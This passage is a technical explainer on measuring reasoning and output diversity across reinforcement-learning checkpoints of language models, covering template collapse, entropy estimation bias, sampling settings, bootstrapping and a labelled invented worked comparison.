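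Trace length also affects some of the estimates. Wang and colleagues divide these by the number of tokens in the trace, so the maximum is 0.01 nats per token for a 200-token trace and 0.02 for a 100-token one. Reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs where they examined length, so a per-token estimate could rise even if the reasoning did not depend more on the prompt.

High retrieval accuracy does not rule out formulaic reasoning, because a trace that copies "ten-sided polygon" from its prompt and continues with stock phrases is still easy to match to that prompt. Low accuracy is more informative, provided the prompts are clearly different.

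### Mutual information and performance

Wang and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks that included Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid), mathematics, web shopping and coding. Without their proposed remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before task success did. Entropy within prompts stayed high, so monitoring entropy alone would have given no warning.

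They then compared runs with different strengths of entropy bonus and KL penalty (which discourages the policy from departing from a reference model) and different prompt filtering. The best proxy they reported for mutual information had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

The proxy correlates with success better than entropy does in these results, but 0.39 is a modest correlation. It accounts for about 15% of the variation in the runs' ranks (0.39² ≈ 0.15). It is probably also a slight overestimate, because it is the highest value among several proxies. Entropy's correlations are so close to zero that they are better evidence of no consistent relation to success than of Wang and colleagues' conclusion that entropy points in the wrong direction.

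Their own comparison of filtering methods on Sokoban shows how loose the link can be. These are four of the 12 distinct runs:

| Prompts used for each update | Success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 0.54 | 2.76 |
| Those supplying 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest reward variance | 45% | 0.36 | 3.01 |
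| Selected by response length | 16% | 0.91 | 1.65 |

The run with the highest success rate had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the run with the highest accuracy had the lowest success rate. Calculated from all 12 runs, the Spearman correlation with success is −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and −0.05 for entropy. Retrieval accuracy is therefore a poor way to rank finished models. The accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether a fall in accuracy predicts a later decline in performance.

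### Does low reward variance cause template collapse?

When all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, but an entropy bonus and a KL penalty still change the policy because neither depends on the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that these terms then dominate the update and gradually erase the differences between the policy's reasoning on different prompts. Meanwhile, the entropy bonus can keep the responses to each prompt varied.

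If the advantage is the reward minus its mean, the size of the reward's contribution to the update is at most the square root of the reward variance times a factor that depends on the policy. Reducing the variance a hundredfold therefore lowers this limit tenfold.

GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which restores them to their usual size when the rewards vary little, unless the rewards are identical. Wang and colleagues show that when the variance is low, this division also amplifies random noise in the rewards.

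When prompts were sorted into six equal groups by reward variance, the contribution from the reward grew steadily with the variance, while the contribution from the entropy and KL terms was about the same in every group. This supports the claim that the entropy and KL terms have more relative influence on low-variance prompts. It doesn't show that the terms make reasoning less dependent on the prompt, because the size of an update doesn't measure its effect on mutual information.

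In a training experiment, the researchers sorted Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate run on each quarter. From the highest variance to the lowest, the mutual information proxy was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, and the success rate was 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Entropy was similar in the highest-variance and lowest-variance runs (2.02 and 1.87). This is good evidence that training on low-variance prompts leads to reasoning that depends less on the prompt.

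Whether the entropy and KL terms are responsible is much less clear, and some of the paper's other results point the other way:

- In one comparison, the proxies fell sharply in the baseline run but stayed stable in runs with entropy or KL regularization. If those terms caused the collapse, strengthening them should have made it worse.
- A KL penalty pulls the policy towards a reference model whose reasoning may itself depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to its reference must have similar mutual information, so a strong penalty can preserve that dependence.
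- Another run kept every prompt but used only the traces with the highest and lowest rewards, which increases the reward variance within each prompt. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual information proxy fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

One could test this directly by training on low-variance prompts with and without the two terms. If mutual information fell equally in both runs, the cause would have to be something else, such as noise in the rewards or the lack of any incentive to use the prompt.

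### When similar reasoning is appropriate

Different prompts sometimes require the same procedure, such as counting twice and halving in the polygon, dodecahedron and handshake problems. If a model approaches each problem in a different confused way before training and then learns this procedure, mutual information may fall while accuracy rises.

Good solutions to problems with a shared structure still use different numbers and relationships, so they should be easy to match to their prompts. To check this, a reader can swap the reasoning between two prompts. If it fits both equally well, it probably contributes little to solving either problem. The shared structure is less worrying if the swapped reasoning fails because, for example, it counts vertices where the other problem has people.

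The evidence for template collapse also comes mainly from agents that act over several turns. Such an agent sees many similar states and can earn a reward without explaining its actions well. The evidence is weaker for mathematics. With PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, the 3B model already reached success rates of 92.6% and 97.9% on the two mathematics tasks. Filtering out low-variance prompts raised the first by 0.6 points and left the second unchanged, while it raised success on Sokoban by 16 points. These results do not show how often template collapse occurs in ordinary RLVR on mathematics problems.

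### Pooling n-grams across prompts

Researchers who have only the response text can roughly check for such sameness by comparing the wording of responses to different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity within prompts by scoring each prompt's 16 responses as a set and averaging the 500 scores. To measure diversity across prompts, they scored a single set made up of one response to each prompt.

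They applied this to a model that summarised Reddit posts, before and after reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human preferences. Diversity within prompts fell substantially on both expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams and sentence embeddings, while diversity across prompts fell only slightly. They interpret the fall across prompts as evidence that the trained model favours a particular style whatever the input.

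That interpretation is plausible, but other things also affect a pooled score. Much of the variety comes from the prompts' topics, so even responses that follow a rigid template look varied when the names and numbers differ. If a model starts restating the question, its score rises even though its reasoning hasn't changed. Response length also matters. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences on a second task, instruction following, and suspected that their measures worked poorly on its longer responses. On summaries, the n-gram score within prompts was already close to its maximum before reinforcement learning, so the score across prompts could not be much higher.

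Some of these problems go away if the researcher compares pairs of responses, measuring the average overlap between two responses to the same prompt and between two responses to different prompts. Both kinds of pair come from the same checkpoint, so length affects them about equally. In the earlier example, two responses to the same prompt share an opening 25% of the time under both diverse reasoning and template collapse. Two responses to different prompts also share an opening 25% of the time under template collapse, but never under diverse reasoning. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders would keep differences in topic from hiding a shared template.

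Even then, the check can miss a template that the model expresses in varied words. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open seven-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 before and after several stages of further training. On story prompts, the length-adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. These scores compare responses to the same prompt, but they could disagree in the same way when responses are pooled across prompts.

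Grammatical patterns can reveal some templates that n-grams miss. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) measures the share of texts with at least one recurring pattern and the number of such patterns per token.

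## Designing a comparison between checkpoints

Whether a checkpoint has "lost diversity" depends on what the variety is for, so a comparison should begin by stating its purpose.

- For exploration in training, variety matters if it changes the reward or brings in a new correct method. The most useful figures are the share of prompts with both right and wrong responses and the number of strategies among the right ones.
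- For repeated sampling with a checker, pass@k is the main figure. Someone who also wants alternatives to choose from needs a strategy count.
- For open-ended writing, readers notice repeated ideas, repeated phrases and sameness from prompt to prompt.

The remaining steps are:

1. Fix the prompts, temperature, top-p, length limit and number of responses per prompt.
2. Sample from both checkpoints, and log token entropy on the same responses that will supply the diversity scores.
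3. Choose one measure of wording and one measure of answers, meaning or strategy before looking at any results.
4. Compute both on equal numbers of responses, corrected for length. For strategies, use equal numbers of correct responses.
5. Report each difference with its uncertainty.

Choosing the measures in advance matters because there are many to choose from. With ten independent measures and no real change, at least one will look significant at the 5% level 40% of the time.

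### Temperature and top-p

A sampler can reshape the next-token distribution with temperature and top-p before it draws a token. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains. Top-p keeps tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches p, then discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

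Two hypothetical checkpoints can each start a solution with one of three tokens, and each token leads to a different strategy. Checkpoint A gives the tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, and checkpoint B gives them 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changes A's probabilities to 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. Sampling with a top-p of 0.9 instead removes A's third token and raises the other two probabilities to 0.87 and 0.13.

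| Setting | Entropy, A | Entropy, B | Strategies in eight responses, A | Strategies in eight responses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no top-p | 0.64 | 0.60 | 2.13 | 1.97 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Temperature 0.6, no top-p | 0.27 | 0.39 | 1.43 | 1.68 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 1.28 | 1.67 |

A is more varied than B in the first row and less varied in the other three. Much of A's variety comes from two unlikely tokens, which low temperature and top-p both suppress.

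In real models too, the sampling settings can determine whether entropy appears to rise or fall between checkpoints. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds and compared the entropy of its word frequencies before and after. Entropy fell by 0.13 bits when the text was sampled without top-p, but rose by 0.22 bits when it was sampled from the same checkpoints with a top-p of 0.9. The amount of text also mattered, as entropy rose in both cases when Srivastava used only the first 13,000 words of each text.

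Default sampling settings can also reverse a result. One of Srivastava's models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, came with a default repetition penalty, which makes the sampler less likely to reuse words. In one experiment, a measure of how evenly the model used its words rose by 0.47 bits with the penalty and fell by 1.18 bits without it. The penalty applied to both the training text and the measured text, so it may have changed the model as well as the measurement. Anyone comparing checkpoints should print the complete sampling configuration, including the defaults.

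The right sampling settings depend on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison of exploration needs the sampler from the training run, which is often temperature 1 without top-p, while a comparison of deployed behavior needs the settings that users will get. A broader claim needs results at several temperatures.

Some researchers instead adjust the temperature until two models have equal entropy. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) compares text generators this way because a generator can score well on fluency just by becoming less varied. But two distributions with equal entropy can still differ. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), a temperature of about 1.9 gave a model the same measured entropy as its training data, but its text still did not match the data's distribution.

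Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is also a mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

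### Entropy estimated from counts is too low

Estimates of answer entropy and strategy entropy usually come from counts, and count-based estimates are too low on average. Small samples miss rare categories, which makes the common ones look more frequent than they are. With K categories and n samples, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n).

The formula follows from the curvature of −p ln p. The observed share of category k averages to the true share pₖ, with variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so this variation lowers the average estimate by about half of (1/pₖ) × pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n, which is (1 − pₖ)/2n. Adding up all K categories gives (K − 1)/2n.

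For 8 possible answers and 32 samples, the shortfall in estimated entropy is 7/64, or 0.11 nats. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compares six estimators, including the Miller–Madow correction, which adds this amount back. The correction should use the true number of possible answers, so using the observed number corrects too little if some answers never appeared in the samples.

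The bias cancels only if both checkpoints have the same K and n. If training reduces eight possible answers to two, the entropy estimate from 32 samples is too low by 0.11 nats before training and 0.02 after, so the measured fall is about 0.09 nats too small. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to answers sampled at successive steps of a solution.

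Unequal sample sizes can make identical checkpoints appear to differ in diversity. With four strategies, an entropy estimate is 0.19 nats too low when based on eight correct responses and 0.05 nats too low when based on 32. Two identical checkpoints sampled at these sizes would appear to differ by 0.14 nats.

The formula becomes unreliable when n is not much larger than K. A quick check is the share of responses whose category appears only once, which estimates the total probability of the categories missing from the sample. If four of 16 responses each use a method that no other response uses, methods outside the sample probably account for about a quarter of the probability. The observed number of categories then also underestimates the true number, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out for groups of responses with the same meaning.

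More elaborate estimators use this missing probability. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) tested eight estimators on ten samples from each of 72 artificial distributions. The paper's own estimator had the lowest average error when there were more categories than samples. In those cases, the estimators with the least bias tended to vary the most from sample to sample, so collecting more responses is better than relying on a correction.

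The choice of estimator can change a conclusion. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of the association between a noun's grammatical gender and the adjectives that describe it. For Spanish, a better estimator reduced the measured association from 20.5% to 10.5% of its maximum possible value.

### Bootstrapping over prompts

A comparison with 100 prompts and 32 responses to each has 3,200 responses per checkpoint, but only 100 independent prompts. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so treating all 3,200 as independent observations usually makes the uncertainty look too small. Miller found a similar problem on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. The standard error was 1.34 when the calculation accounted for the grouping of questions by passage and 0.44 when it did not.

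The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. To apply it to prompts:

1. Compute the diversity score for each prompt at both checkpoints, and subtract one from the other.
2. Draw 100 prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Average their differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

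All responses to a prompt should stay together throughout the comparison. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this for 20 items with 84 responses each. Prompts that paraphrase the same question should also stay together.

Resampling individual responses also makes the set look less diverse than it is. Drawing 32 responses with replacement from a set of 32 yields only about 20 different ones on average, and the exact copies lower n-gram diversity and raise Self-BLEU.

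Subtracting the checkpoints' diversity scores prompt by prompt makes the comparison more sensitive, because some prompts allow more variety than others at every checkpoint. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this can help when comparing accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. The smallest detectable difference is about 11 percentage points when comparing overall averages, 8 when pairing results by problem, and between 2 and 4 when also averaging many responses per problem.

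Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the sampling noise, not the uncertainty about whether another set of prompts would give the same result. Wang notes that a training curve never shows this uncertainty because it uses the same questions at every step.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two useful safeguards. The first is a null test, which compares two separate samples from the same model. If the procedure finds a clear difference between them, something is wrong with it. The second is an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researcher would consider unimportant, set before the comparison. The whole confidence interval for the difference should lie within this margin before the researcher concludes that diversity held steady. An interval that includes zero but extends beyond the margin may only mean that the data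 are too noisy.

### Training seeds

Comparing responses across a set of prompts is enough to choose between two saved checkpoints. A claim about a training method also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because one run may be unusual.

Results can vary widely between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. Three runs are too few to estimate this standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the true standard deviation were 4.4 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods with 80% probability would take about a dozen runs of each.

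Fu and colleagues trained GRPO and VEPO with three seeds each. On the 7B model, VEPO's accuracy gains were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, but they did not report strategy counts by seed.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether 400 steps of GRPO have narrowed the range of methods a model could explore in further training. All the numbers here are invented. The researcher samples 32 responses to each of 100 problems at temperature 1 without top-p, then measures n-gram diversity (N = 2) and the number of strategies in eight correct responses. A change of less than 0.15 strategies will count as unimportant.

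These are the raw counts for the polygon problem:

| | Starting model | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 32 responses | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Sum of token entropies (nats) | 2,880 | 1,188 |
| Correct responses | 16 | 28 |
| Correct responses that halve / subtract the sides / add vertices | 9 / 5 / 2 | 16 / 8 / 4 |
| Different words in eight correct responses, cut to 100 words each | 200 of 800 | 144 of 800 |
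| Different bigrams in the same text | 475 of 792 | 356 of 792 |

Token entropy falls from 2,880/9,600 = 0.30 nats to 1,188/9,900 = 0.12. Wrong responses often have higher entropy, so the researcher also computes it for correct responses alone. Entropy there falls from 0.26 to 0.11, so the drop in errors explains little of the decline. N-gram diversity falls from 200/800 × 475/792 = 0.15 to 144/800 × 356/792 = 0.08.

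To count strategies, the researcher applies the pass@k formula to the correct responses, treating those that use a given strategy as successes. With k = 8, the formula gives the chance that the strategy appears at least once in eight correct responses drawn at random. Adding the chances for the three strategies gives the expected number of strategies in those eight responses, which is 1.000 + 0.987 + 0.767 = 2.75 for the starting model and 1.000 + 0.959 + 0.763 = 2.72 at step 400.

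Both checkpoints have at least eight correct responses on 80 of the 100 problems. The researcher averages the scores over those 80 and bootstraps over problems:

| | Starting model | Step 400 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (nats) | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.18 (−0.20 to −0.16) |
| N-gram diversity | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.06 (−0.07 to −0.05) |
| Strategies in eight correct responses | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 (−0.10 to +0.04) |

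The interval for strategies lies within the margin of 0.15. A null test on two samples from the starting model gives a difference of 0.01. The researcher also checks 100 pairs of solutions from each checkpoint by hand and finds similar error rates in the strategy labels. Reading the responses shows that the step 400 checkpoint opens almost every solution with the same restatement of the problem and always writes formulas in the same notation.

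On the problems that both models can solve, this checkpoint has lost variety in wording but kept its strategies. The comparison doesn't cover the other 20 problems, where losing strategies could matter more for exploration.

The researcher then repeats the training with two more seeds. The changes in strategy count across the three runs are −0.03, +0.04 and −0.07, with a mean of −0.02 and a 95% interval of −0.16 to +0.12. The interval extends slightly beyond the margin, so three runs are not quite enough to conclude that the training method preserves strategies in general.

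### Interpreting patterns of metrics

Incoherent text can also produce high entropy and varied wording. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output sampled at temperature 1.5, the share of distinct bigrams rose by 0.34, but the model's perplexity on human text (higher means worse prediction) grew to 110 times its original value. Fu and colleagues describe a run in which token entropy surged after step 150 while accuracy levelled off or fell.

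Lexical scores can also miss a decline in quality. With training text sampled at temperature 1, Srivastava found almost no change in the share of distinct bigrams or in Self-BLEU, even though perplexity rose to 3.8 times its earlier value. A comparison of diversity therefore also needs a separate measure of quality, such as accuracy.

A change in response length can shift average entropy even if the model's entropy at each position stays the same. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, found that entropy falls as a response proceeds. If it averages 0.3 nats over the first 200 tokens and 0.1 after that, a 400-token response averages 0.20 nats and a 1,000-token response averages 0.14. Comparing checkpoints at the same token positions removes this effect. Yang used position-matched comparisons for reasoning models and models that answer directly. The reasoning models had fewer effective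 choices per token at every length, so length alone did not explain the gap.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy and n-gram diversity rise, accuracy does not | Incoherent text, or exploration that has not yet paid off | Read a random sample, and count strategies among correct responses |
| N-gram diversity falls, accuracy holds or rises | A standard format, or fewer methods | Remove the shared headings and phrases and recompute, then count strategies |
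| Entropy and n-gram diversity change along with response length | Length alone, or a real change in variety | Recompute both on the same token positions |
| Answer entropy falls, accuracy rises | Fewer errors, or fewer errors and fewer methods | Count strategies in equal numbers of correct responses |
| Answer entropy falls, accuracy does not rise | Repetition of one wrong answer, or fewer unfinished responses | List the wrong answers, and report unfinished responses separately |
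| N-gram diversity rises, strategy count falls | More paraphrases of fewer methods, or errors by the strategy judge | Label a sample of pairs from each checkpoint by hand |
| Scores within prompts hold, but responses seem monotonous | A template shared across prompts, or prompts that need the same method | Swap reasoning between prompts, or estimate its mutual information with the prompt |
| Entropy and diversity fall together during one run | A direct link, or two separate trends | Compare several runs at the same training step |
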